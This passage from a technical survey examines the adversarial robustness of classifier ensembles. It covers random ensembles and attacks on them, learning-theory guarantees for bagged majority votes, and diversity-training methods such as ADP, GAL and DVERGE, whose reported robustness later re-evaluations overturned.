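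ARC also shows that vulnerable sets can overlap heavily even when most perturbations that fool one network do not transfer to the others. The paper tested a random choice among three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that tries to give members different weaknesses. About 87% of the perturbations aimed at one member failed against the others. If the vulnerable sets had been separate, no perturbation could have fooled more than one of the three, and robust accuracy would have been close to 67%. Under ARC it was 14.9%, so on average 85% of the members misclassified the same perturbed input. An adversary who looks for a point that fools several members therefore usually finds one.

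### When random choice helps

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the exact condition for two members. Let p be the share of inputs on which the adversary can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation, and let η₁ and η₂ be the members' robust errors. Random choice beats both members exactly when

p > |η₁ − η₂|

The best probabilities are then always one half each, and the ensemble's robust error is (η₁ + η₂ − p)/2. Otherwise, using the more robust member every time is best. For example, with robust errors of 50% and 55% and p = 15%, the ensemble's robust error is 45%. If p is 4% instead, choosing between the members at random has no benefit.

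The same reasoning would have cast doubt on Pinot and colleagues' result without any new attack. Their robust network had a robust error of at least 58%, and the adversary can fool the fragile network on practically every input. In the best case for the ensemble, no perturbation fools both networks, so the adversary fools the robust network on 58% of inputs and the fragile one on the remaining 42%. The ensemble uses the two networks with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a robust error of 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42% = 54.8%. Robust accuracy could therefore not have exceeded 45.2%, ten points below the reported figure.

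If an ensemble's M members are numbered in order of increasing robust error, the ensemble's robust error is at least the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the robust error of the k-th member. Four equally robust members can at best reduce the robust error to a quarter of a single member's, and only if no perturbation fools more than one of them.

The paper's training method, BARRE, is designed to approach this limit. It trains the members in sequence, each starting from the previous one's parameters, on perturbations that attack the whole random ensemble. It also adjusts the probabilities during training. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18s had a robust accuracy of 52.1% under ARC, compared with 48.7% for one. If the members were equally robust, the limit would be a robust error of 12.8%, but the measured error was 47.9%. The vulnerable sets of these networks must therefore overlap on most of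 the inputs where the adversary succeeds.

Four networks with ordinary adversarial training and different random starting points achieved most of BARRE's gain, reaching 51.4%. Averaging four margin-boosted networks gave 52.2%, practically the same as BARRE, but each prediction took four times as much computation.

Overlap matters less if the defender can respond after an attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who keeps many models that fit the data about equally well and switches to another after discovering an attack on the current one. A known perturbation then succeeds only if it fools every available model. On a dataset about reoffending, more diverse collections of small decision trees resisted such attacks better, but disclosing more trees made it easier to reconstruct the training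 data. Switching does not protect against a new attack on the replacement model.

### Can a deterministic classifier do as well?

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier has a robust error at least as low. For an ensemble, one such deterministic classifier returns the positive label whenever the members that choose it have a total weight above some threshold.

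To see why, suppose the worst perturbation of a positive input leaves 70% of the weight on the positive label. The random ensemble is wrong 30% of the time. The threshold rule is wrong only if t is at least 0.7, which is 30% of the possible values between 0 and 1. These proportions match for every input, positive or negative. Averaged over all thresholds, the rule therefore has the same robust error as the random ensemble, so at least one threshold does as well or better.

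With two equally weighted members, the threshold rule returns "positive" either when at least one member does or only when both do, depending on the threshold. Consider inputs where the adversary can fool either member but not both at once. The random choice is wrong on half of these. The "at least one" rule fails on all the negative inputs and none of the positive ones, so if 60% are positive, its robust error is 40%.

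Pinot and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this because their adversary incurs a penalty for each attack. An attack that succeeds half the time incurs the same penalty as one that always succeeds, which gives random choice an advantage that ordinary robust error does not measure. Random choice also still requires less computation.

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study the classification of discrete data with more than two labels. They conclude that randomisation can be crucial in this setting.

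Three equally common inputs, with labels A, B and C, are enough for an example. Each pair of inputs has one altered version in common, but no altered version belongs to all three. A deterministic classifier has to choose a single label at each shared point, so it fails on at least one input of every pair. It can therefore be robust on at most one of the three inputs, which limits its robust accuracy to 33%. Suppose two members both classify the unaltered inputs correctly. One answers A at the point shared by A and B, B at the point shared by B and C, and C at the point shared by C and A. The other gives the other label at each point. The adversary can fool either member on every input, so each has a robust accuracy of zero. But whichever input the adversary alters, one of the two members gives the correct label at the shared point, so choosing between them at random gives a robust accuracy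 of 50%.

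## Learning guarantees for majority votes of robust models

Margin boosting can make a vote perfectly robust on the training set, but its theorem does not cover new inputs. Results from learning theory do cover them. For some classes of classifiers, a majority vote of members can learn to be robust on new inputs, while RERM and every other method that returns a single member of the class fail however many examples they are given.

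### Proper and improper learning

A learning method is proper if it always returns a classifier from the chosen class, and improper if it may return any function. RERM is proper. A method that returns a vote of several linear classifiers is improper for the class of linear classifiers, because the vote's decision boundary can be nonlinear.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that some classes of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly only by improper methods, which may output a classifier outside the class. Ordinary learning rarely needs such methods. For any class of finite VC dimension, picking the member that makes the fewest errors on the training set is proper and needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

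Here n is the number of training examples, d_VC is the VC dimension of the class, η is the learner's target robust error, and δ is its allowed probability of failure. Most of the theorems assume two labels and the realisable case, in which some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

For n = 10, the counterexample uses 30 positively labeled inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class has ten weak inputs. It labels one altered version of each weak input negative and everything else positive. The class has one classifier for every choice of ten weak inputs, about 30 million, and no two classifiers mislabel the same altered version.

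The VC dimension of this class is 1. To shatter two points, the class would have to give them all four pairs of labels. If one classifier mislabels both points, every classifier in the class gives them the same label. If different classifiers mislabel them, no classifier labels both negative.

Examples come from only 20 of the 30 inputs, each equally likely, and the learner does not know which 20. One classifier has all its weak inputs among the other ten, so its robust error is zero. A proper learner sees at most ten inputs and must then choose a classifier with ten weak ones. It does best to choose one whose weak inputs are all unseen, but at least half of the unseen inputs belong to the 20. On average, at least five of the 20 are weak, so the expected robust error is at least 25%.

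The same construction with 3n inputs works for every n, and some choice of the 2n inputs gives a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then merge the classes for all n into one class, whose VC dimension is still 1. For the merged class, any proper learner fails on some distribution, however many examples it gets.

A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class solves the 30-input task. As in the earlier example of three members with separate vulnerable sets, no altered input fools more than one of them, so the vote is always positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" is as simple as possible. Proper learning fails here because the class excludes that classifier, not because the task requires high capacity.

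### A vote that learns every class of finite VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some vote can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, for any perturbation set. Their method uses boosting:

1. Collect all the altered versions of the training examples. There may be infinitely many, but the method can merge versions that all candidate models label alike, which leaves a finite number. The candidates are the models that RERM returns for small subsets of the training set.
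2. Put weights on these versions. By classical learning theory, there is a set of about d_VC versions such that every classifier in the class that fits them has a weighted error below 1/3. Running RERM on the original examples behind those versions produces such a classifier, because the model it returns is right on their entire perturbation sets.
3. Increase the weights of the versions that the new model gets wrong, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the models are right on every altered version, so their vote is robust on the whole training set.

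The vote also works on new inputs because it depends on only a few of the training examples. If k examples determine all its members, the other n − k serve as a test set. A vote with a robust error above η passes this test with probability at most (1 − η)^(n−k), and there are at most n^k ways to choose the k examples. With probability 1 − δ, the robust error is therefore at most

(k · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

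With k = 100, n = 50,000 and δ = 1%, this is 2.2%.

However, k is about d_VC times the dual VC dimension d*, which can be exponential in d_VC. The method also needs on the order of n^d_VC calls to RERM, which is about a billion when d_VC = 3 and n = 1,000.

### Bagging robust models

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed both drawbacks with a much simpler algorithm:

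1. Choose a number of members N, proportional to d* + log(1/δ).
2. For each member, draw a random whole number t between n/4 and n − 1.
3. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples. This is the member's bootstrap sample, and some examples appear in it several times while others are missing.
4. Run RERM on the bootstrap sample to get the member.
5. Return the majority vote of the N members.

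In the realisable case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has a robust error of

O( d_VC/n + log(1/δ)/n )

The constant hidden in the O is the same for every class, perturbation set and distribution. Unlike in boosting, the N training runs can happen in parallel.

The bound does not depend on k, the number of altered versions an input has. An earlier bound by Attias and colleagues contained the factor k · log k, which Montasser and colleagues reduced to roughly log k. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, k is about 10^3780, so even log k is about 8,700.

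### Few models err at any one perturbation

The proof compares two quantities for models trained on different random samples. The notation f_S stands for the model that RERM returns for the sample S:

- E over (x, y) of [ max over z of P_S( f_S(z) ≠ y ) ]
- E over (x, y) of [ P_S( f_S(z) ≠ y for some z ) ]

In both expressions, z ranges over the perturbation set of x. In the upper expression, the adversary must choose one altered input for the collection of models. In the lower expression, the adversary can choose a different altered input for each model, and the result equals the expected robust error of a single model. Montasser proves that the upper expression shrinks roughly as d_VC/n. The lower expression can stay above a constant for every n, as the 30-input example and its larger versions show.

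We can see why the upper quantity shrinks by fixing one altered version φ(x) of every input x before drawing any training data. RERM makes each model correct on the entire perturbation set of every example in its sample, including at φ(x). At the points φ(x), the model is therefore an ordinary classifier that fits its training data. By classical theory, its average error at φ(x) for new x is about d_VC/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

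This holds for every φ, including the one that picks whichever altered version fools the largest share of models. That choice depends on the distribution of models but not on any particular training sample, so we can fix it in advance. The argument doesn't apply to an adversary who faces a single model, because that adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing the model.

The algorithm has only one training set, so the proof has to replace fresh samples with bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample omits any given example with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The example is new to the models trained without it, while the models trained with it classify its entire perturbation set correctly. If the vote of the models trained without it fails at some perturbation, at least half of them are wrong there, or at least about 18% of all the models. By the previous argument, this can happen for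 only a few examples. The random cut-off t turns this statement about averages into one that holds with high probability.

### The dual VC dimension and the number of members

The vote over all possible bootstrap samples would have n^n members for a sample of size n, but N randomly chosen members can approximate it. Because the adversary can present any altered input, the approximation has to be close to the full vote at every input at once. This requires more members than accuracy at a single point, for which a handful would be enough.

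This is a uniform convergence problem with the roles of inputs and classifiers reversed. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. For half-planes, d* is 2, while the VC dimension is 3. Two lines can divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of two answers, but three lines create at most seven regions, and eight are needed.

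With N proportional to d* + log(1/δ), the sampled vote share is close enough to the full vote share at every input that a majority of more than three quarters in the full vote remains a majority in the sample. On most inputs, more than three quarters of the full vote is correct throughout the perturbation set, so the sampled majority is correct there too.

| Class | d_VC | d* |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the origin, 3,072 dimensions | 3,072 | 3,072 |
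| Worst case, d_VC = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst case, d_VC = 10 | 10 | 2,047 |
| Worst case, d_VC = 20 | 20 | 2,097,151 |

Montasser gives d* = d_VC for half-spaces. This is exact when their boundaries pass through the origin, but if the boundaries can lie anywhere, d* is one less than d_VC. The largest d* can be for any class is 2^(d_VC+1) − 1.

Some classes need this many calls. For every d_VC and every n, Montasser constructs such classes with the largest possible d*. On these classes, any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to RERM can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

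The construction has d_VC = 1 and a very large number of classifiers, and no input fools more than one of them. The target classifier is perfectly robust, but the adversary can fool each of the others on almost every example. The training data rule out too few classifiers to identify the target, so RERM almost certainly returns others.

Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives classifiers f and g. The adversary can present either a positive input that fools only f or a negative input that fools only g. In both cases f answers "negative" and g answers "positive", so the learner has to guess no matter how it combines them, whereas a third classifier would break the tie.

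For larger d_VC, an input can fool up to B = 2^d_VC − 1 classifiers, and d* is 2B + 1. The adversary divides the returned classifiers into two groups of at most B. It then presents either a positive input that fools one group or a negative input that fools the other, and each classifier gives the same answer on both inputs. More training data does not help, because the construction has far more inputs than the training set covers.

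Montasser notes that in ordinary learning, a majority vote of only three independently trained models achieves the optimal rate. The lower bound for robust learning applies to learners that can access the class only by calling RERM, so a learner with direct access to a description of the class might need fewer calls.

### Keeping each example with probability one half

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently obtained the same rate slightly later, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, using a different way of sampling. Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the training set and takes the majority vote. This amounts to sampling subsets by keeping each example with probability 1/2.

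The proof counts leave-one-out mistakes. Let q be the number of training examples on which the adversary can fool the vote trained without that example, and fix one fooling perturbation for each:

1. Half of all subsets omit a given example, and at least half of the models trained on those are wrong at its fixed perturbation. So at least a quarter of all models are wrong there.
2. It follows that at least one model in 16 is wrong at q/5 or more of the q perturbations.
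3. The class can produce at most (e·q/d_VC)^d_VC different patterns of errors at these q points. (This is Sauer's lemma, which applies when q is at least d_VC.) Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore be very common.
4. A model that is wrong at an example's perturbation cannot have trained on that example. All the subsets behind the common pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

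Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (e·q/d_VC)^d_VC, so q is at most 60 · d_VC. The expected robust error of the vote on a new example is therefore at most 60 · d_VC/(n + 1). With d_VC = 10 and n = 50,000, this bound is 1.2%.

The exact vote has 2^n members, but a random selection of them also works here. The high-probability version uses many initial portions of the training set, and each portion requires a number of randomly selected members proportional to d*, plus logarithmic terms.

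Hanneke and Shaeiri go further than Montasser when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, their learner's robust error exceeds R* by at most a constant times

√( R* · (d_VC + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d_VC + log(1/δ))/n

A fixed threshold of one half is too crude in this case, so the learner chooses the threshold using a held-out third of the data. Montasser also covers this case by boosting the bagged votes into a vote of votes, but the bound has an extra factor of log n.

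To guarantee a robust error within η of the best, the new learner needs on the order of (d_VC + log(1/δ))/η² examples, or (d_VC + log(1/δ))/η in the realisable case. Both rates are optimal, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary cannot alter any input, and it already needs this many examples in the worst case.

Sometimes a single model can replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of a class, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of members, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority wherever less than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees. If k is finite, a proper learner succeeds with on the order of (k · d_VC · log k + log(1/δ))/η examples. The merged class on which every proper learner fails must therefore have an infinite projection number.

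### Why robust learning can still need more data

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* because the two papers make different comparisons. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest for robust learning, while Schmidt and colleagues compare ordinary and robust learning on the same easy distribution.

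| Linear classifiers in d dimensions | Examples for standard accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task | 1 | about √d |
| Hardest realisable distribution | about d/η | about d/η |

Even under attack, the Gaussian task needs far fewer examples than the hardest distribution, so its extra cost does not contradict the new theorems.

The same distinction applies to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, where 50,000 examples are too few to robustly learn an arbitrary function of 22 random bits. A class that contains a robust classifier for every such function has a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million, so the new theorems give no guarantee for 50,000 examples.

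Photographs are also far from the worst case for ordinary learning, since networks with millions of parameters learn to classify them from 50,000 examples. The worst-case theorems therefore do not rule out that learning to classify photographs robustly takes many more examples than learning to classify them ordinarily.

An adversary can even reduce the number of examples needed. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all functions on an infinite set, with an adversary who can turn any input into any other. Without the adversary, this class cannot be learned because its VC dimension is infinite. Under attack, only the two constant classifiers can have robust error below 100%, and in the realisable case one example is enough to choose between them.

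### How rich a class of votes is

Majority votes of k classifiers from a class of VC dimension d_VC form a richer class, whose VC dimension is at most of order k · d_VC · log k. On m points, the original class can produce at most (e·m/d_VC)^d_VC labellings. The members' labellings determine the vote's, so votes can produce at most (e·m/d_VC)^(k·d_VC). Shattering the points requires all 2^m labellings, which limits how large m can be. For five members, the VC dimension is at most about 33 · d_VC. *Near-tight closure bounds for Littlestone and threshold dimensions* (2020) credits the general bound to Dudley (1978) and notes that it holds for any rule that combines k yes-or-no answers into one.

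The logarithm is sometimes necessary. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) proved in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* that unions of k half-spaces in four or more dimensions have a VC dimension of order k · d_VC · log k. Several earlier papers had wrongly assumed there was no logarithm. The result also applies to majority votes. If k half-spaces vote alongside k − 1 classifiers that always answer "positive", the majority of the 2k − 1 votes is positive exactly when at least one half-space contains the point.

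A single larger network can have this extra richness too. A vote of k networks with W weights each is roughly one network with kW weights, so Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound on its VC dimension is about the same as for any other network of that size and depth.

The extra richness also doesn't increase the number of examples that bagging needs. The bounds depend on the VC dimension of the members' class, whereas a uniform convergence bound for all votes of k members would be larger by a factor of about k · log k, which could be exponential in d_VC when k = d*.

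Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be a form of overparameterisation, and so another way to supply the capacity that robust generalisation needs, though they give no formal equivalence. The 30-input example fits this interpretation poorly, because the successful vote is simpler than any of its members. A better explanation of the theorems is that voting averages out errors that the members do not share.

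### From the theorems to neural networks

Both bagging theorems assume exact RERM. In the realisable case, their proofs require each ensemble member to correctly classify every allowed perturbation of every example it trained on. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, and the networks it produces can misclassify perturbed versions of some of their own training images.

The realisable case also requires the class to contain a perfectly robust network, but the best known CIFAR-10 networks still have a robust error of about 26%. The more general theorem guarantees only a vote that is nearly as robust as the best single network in the class, so if all networks of a given size are fragile, it gives no reason to expect a robust vote. The theorems therefore concern how hard it is to learn a robust classifier, not whether present networks are too small to represent one.

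For large networks, the bounds are also too weak to be useful. Even for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 pixels, where d_VC is 3,073, the bound of 60 · d_VC/(n + 1) exceeds 100% with 50,000 images. A network with millions of weights can have a far larger VC dimension. The only known bound on d* for networks of threshold units is polynomial in d_VC, so the vote could need far more members than anyone could train.

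Bagging also gives each member less data. In binomial bagging, each member trains on half the training examples on average. In Montasser's algorithm, it trains on about 40% of the distinct examples, because the bootstrap sample comes from only part of the training set and contains repeats. Prach and Lampert's certified networks lost about five percentage points when trained on half the data, and a bagged ensemble of such networks would have to recover that loss before it could improve on a single network trained on all the data.

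Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails for any neural network class of practical interest. The classifiers in their counterexample err at isolated points that the construction places one by one, and trained networks may behave differently. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging adversarially trained networks could reduce robust overfitting. Bagging could plausibly help if networks trained on different subsets overfit in different places, but networks trained on the same images have been found to have heavily overlapping vulnerable sets.

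## Ensembles trained for diversity and their evaluation

Bagging makes the members of an ensemble differ by giving them different training examples. Most robust ensemble methods for neural networks instead train every member on the same images and penalise them for being too similar. Such penalties can make perturbations much less likely to transfer between members, but ensembles that rely on diversity without adversarial training have shown little or no robustness to stronger attacks.

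### Why members share vulnerable points

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces the vulnerability that separately trained networks share to non-robust features. These are patterns that correlate with the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, like the weak clues in Nakkiran's task. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn similar non-robust features, even if different random starting points give them different weights, because the same patterns are useful to all of them. A perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network therefore often reverses it for the others.

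Transfer matters most to a black-box adversary, who cannot inspect the ensemble and must compute perturbations on a substitute network. A white-box adversary knows every weight and can search directly for a point that fools several members at once. Robust error measures performance against the white-box adversary, because it takes the maximum over all perturbations. The claims made for some diversity methods covered only black-box attacks.

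### Disagreement about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. It encourages members to agree on the correct class but disagree about which wrong classes are the next most likely. For each training image, the method removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and scales the remaining list to length 1. The diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span, which is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if any two coincide. The loss is

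Σ (cross-entropy of each member) − α · H(average prediction) − β · log(diversity)

H is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly. The diversity term requires it because the optimum would otherwise be for each member to put all its probability on the correct class.

With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution assigns each member a different three of the nine wrong classes. At α = 2, the setting used in the experiments, each member gives the correct class a probability of about 59% and each of its three wrong classes about 14%. If a perturbation pushes one member from "frog" towards "bird", the other two are meant to still give "bird" a very low probability.

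Pang and colleagues tested adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training on an ensemble of three ResNet-20s, small networks with about 270,000 parameters each. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ADP slightly reduced the ensemble's error, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became less accurate. Under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual perturbation limit, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. However, ADP's penalty applies only to predictions on the unaltered training images, so it doesn't directly constrain how the members behave elsewhere in the perturbation set.

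### Misaligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared the members' loss gradients instead. If two gradients point the same way, a step that raises one member's loss also raises the other's. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) adds up the similarity of every pair:

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(g_a, g_b) )

Here g_a and g_b are the gradients of two members with respect to the input, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. With five members, GAL is 3.30 if all the gradients are parallel and 2.30 if they are at right angles. Five gradients cannot all point in opposite directions. The average cosine between pairs of N vectors is at least −1/(N − 1), so GAL cannot fall below 2.05.

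The claims for GAL cover only transferred perturbations. On CIFAR-10, GAL raised the accuracy of an ensemble of five ResNet-20s from 10.2% to 50.0% under a momentum-based attack computed on a separately trained ensemble at ε = 0.03. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

The angle between two gradients at x does not settle whether one perturbation can raise both losses. Suppose the gradients have length B, the cosine between them is s, and β limits how quickly each gradient can change as the input moves. For a perturbation of length ε, the smaller of the two increases in loss is at most

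εB · √((1 + s)/2) + βε²/2

The first term is εB if the gradients are parallel, 0.71εB if they are at right angles, and zero only if they point in opposite directions. Even then the second term remains, so a rough loss surface can still allow transfer. The bound on transferability in *TRS* (2021) also depends on both gradient similarity and smoothness. Its training method, transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training, therefore penalises aligned gradients and also large ones, which makes the members smoother. It adds the average penalty over all pairs of members (3 pairs for three members, 28 for eight) to their average cross-entropy.

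### Different non-robust features

DVERGE tries to separate the vulnerabilities themselves. Take an image of a truck and an image of a frog. The method makes small changes to the truck until one layer of member 1 responds to it much as it does to the frog. The result still looks like a truck, but member 1 is likely to call it a frog. The other members then train to call it a truck. For member i, the loss is

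E Σ_{j ≠ i} L( f_i(x′_j), y_s )

where x′_j is the altered image made with member j and y_s is the label of the image that was altered. The members take turns, so each one learns to resist perturbations that exploit the others. Adversarial training would make each member resist perturbations aimed at itself, which is harder. A DVERGE member may go on using non-robust features as long as they differ from those of the other members.

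Yang and colleagues measured how often perturbations that fooled one member of a three-ResNet-20 ensemble also fooled another. They used 50-step PGD at ε = 0.03 on images that every member initially classified correctly. In the ADP ensemble, 60% to 70% of the perturbations transferred between members, and in the GAL ensemble, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members. For DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of successful perturbations fooled another member.

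Such low transfer does not prevent a white-box adversary from fooling the members together, as the ARC attack did with three DVERGE networks. Nakkiran's example with a hundred thousand clues shows how this can happen. If one linear classifier adds up the odd-numbered clues and another the even-numbered ones, their gradients are at right angles, and a perturbation of one classifier's clues does not transfer to the other. But an ℓ∞ adversary can change every clue at once, and with ε = 1/2 a single perturbation fools both classifiers on practically every input.

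Yang and colleagues themselves described DVERGE's white-box robustness as "quite low" without adversarial training.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

Before these methods appeared, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*: two ways of simplifying an image before classifying it, used together; an ensemble of specialist networks; and three independently designed detectors. An adversary who knew about the defences defeated all three combinations with small perturbations.

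The perturbations needed to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average ℓ2 length of 0.214. Reducing the number of colour levels raised this to 0.945, while smoothing the image gave 0.205. For comparison, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. Using both defences together to detect altered images was not much stronger than reducing the colours alone. He et al. also found that perturbations designed for one defence often worked against others, which may explain why combining them helped so little.

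*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles. Its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

One of these was ADP, whose original tests had stopped too early. Letting the same kind of attack run until it stopped improving cut accuracy from 48.4% to 10%, and repeated and more varied attacks cut it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues were right to be suspicious of ADP, partly because it appeared more robust than adversarial training at ε = 0.02, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. But those two figures come from different attacks, and under PGD the adversarially trained ensemble was ahead, with 32.8%.

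Another ensemble gave each member a different yes-or-no task, so that each class had its own code of answers and a few wrong answers would not matter. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversary with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then exceed 10% on ten equally common classes, so the attack used in the evaluation must have been failing. The third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote of one ordinary network and two whose weights and activations were stored with only a few bits.

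Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence looked more promising. It stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, passes them through one network, and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its members therefore share most of their weights, unlike those of an ordinary ensemble. Attempts to turn a blank image into a cat produced cat-like shapes, a property that many robust networks have. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* trained the defence with the published code, using a ResNet-152 without adversarial training, and first reproduced the high accuracy under AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks then removed most of it:

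| Ensemble | ε | Original evaluation | Adaptive evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 originally, 0.031 later | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Multi-resolution, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 62% | 11% |
| Multi-resolution, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 48% | 14% |

The multi-resolution results come from 100 test images and vary by a few points between runs, which is far too little to affect the conclusion. Fort found a bug in the evaluators' first version that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The table gives the corrected figures.

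### How ensembles hide their gradients

Ensembles can cause gradient masking in several ways.

Averaging the members can cancel their gradients, as in random ensembles. If the members' gradients have equal length and are as misaligned as GAL can make them, they sum to zero.

Voting and sorting cause a different problem. A small change to the input usually changes no vote, so the gradient of the vote count is zero almost everywhere. A rule that selects one score from a sorted list does have a gradient, but that gradient can change abruptly when another score takes the selected place. The multi-resolution defence used a rule of this kind, and the rule obstructed the attack. Perturbations computed for the real model left it with 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while perturbations computed for a version with a plain average left the real model with 32.6%.

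Randomness makes a model's gradients noisy because each evaluation uses different random choices. Successive gradients therefore belong to slightly different functions and may point in conflicting directions. The evaluators plotted the multi-resolution model's loss around an image and found many sharp spikes. The surface was much smoother when they held the random choices fixed.

Numerical rounding can have the same effect. The error-correcting ensemble squashed each member's output to between 0 and 1 and then took logarithms, which made the gradients unstable.

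### Adding adversarial training to diversity

Later methods train the members on perturbed images and also encourage them to differ. Pang and colleagues had already tried this with ADP, which raised a PGD-trained ensemble's accuracy against ten-step PGD at ε = 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%, but the same attack had overstated the robustness of ADP alone.

Yang and colleagues found that adding DVERGE to adversarial training in an ensemble of five ResNet-20s improved accuracy on unaltered images and under transferred attacks, but reduced it under white-box attacks with larger perturbations. They attribute the reduction to limited capacity, since an ensemble of fixed size that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones.

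In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) offer a theorem to explain why two adversarially trained networks should do better than one. It concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two examples from different classes so close together that a smooth network tends to give them the same label, so if it gets one right, it gets the other wrong. Two networks that favour different examples can together get both right if each is more confident when it is correct. In Deng and Mu's illustration, one network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.90 and 0.36, and the other gives them 0.37 and 0.89. The averages are 0.635 and 0.625, so the ensemble classifies both examples correctly.

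Let q be the probability that a network gets one particular example of the pair right and the other wrong. It favours either example with probability 2q in total, and the proof counts both examples as errors the rest of the time. A single network's error rate is therefore 1 − q. Two networks fall into one of three cases:

- With probability 2q², they favour different examples and the ensemble makes no errors.
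- With probability 2q², they favour the same example and the ensemble gets the other one wrong.
- Otherwise, the proof again assumes that both examples are wrong.

The ensemble's error rate is then at most 1 − 3q², which is lower than 1 − q whenever q is above 1/3. Deng and Mu write q as p − p²/2, so they require p to be at least 42.5%. If p is 50%, the error rate is 62.5% for one network and at most 57.8% for two.

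These assumptions leave out much of what makes ensembles vulnerable. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each network favours an example independently of the other, but networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. The error rate also applies to fixed examples, with no adversary searching for a point where the wrong network is more confident. Finally, the theorem compares an ensemble of two multilayer perceptrons (simple fully connected networks) with a single one, so the ensemble's advantage may come from having twice as many parameters.

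Deng and Mu estimated p from the share of perturbed images that individual members classified correctly. This was 41.9% for ADP, just below the threshold, and between 46.0% and 51.0% for three ensembles trained with their own method. But the theorem also requires a correct prediction to have a probability above one half, and between 20% and 50% of the correct predictions in those three ensembles did not meet this requirement. Excluding them reduces p to between 26% and 38%, so none of the three ensembles meets the condition.

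Interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) fine-tunes an existing ensemble on perturbations that attack all the members together. It usually assigns each perturbed image to one of the members that already handle it best. With eight members, the best one receives it about half the time and the second best a quarter of the time. iGAT also penalizes confident mistakes on images that the whole ensemble gets wrong.

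On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, iGAT raised an ensemble of eight ADP-trained ResNet-20s from 35.5% to 40.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ensembles trained with three other methods gained 0.1 to 1.8 points, and on CIFAR-100 one ensemble became less robust. The advertised improvement of "up to 17%" is a relative gain, from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD.

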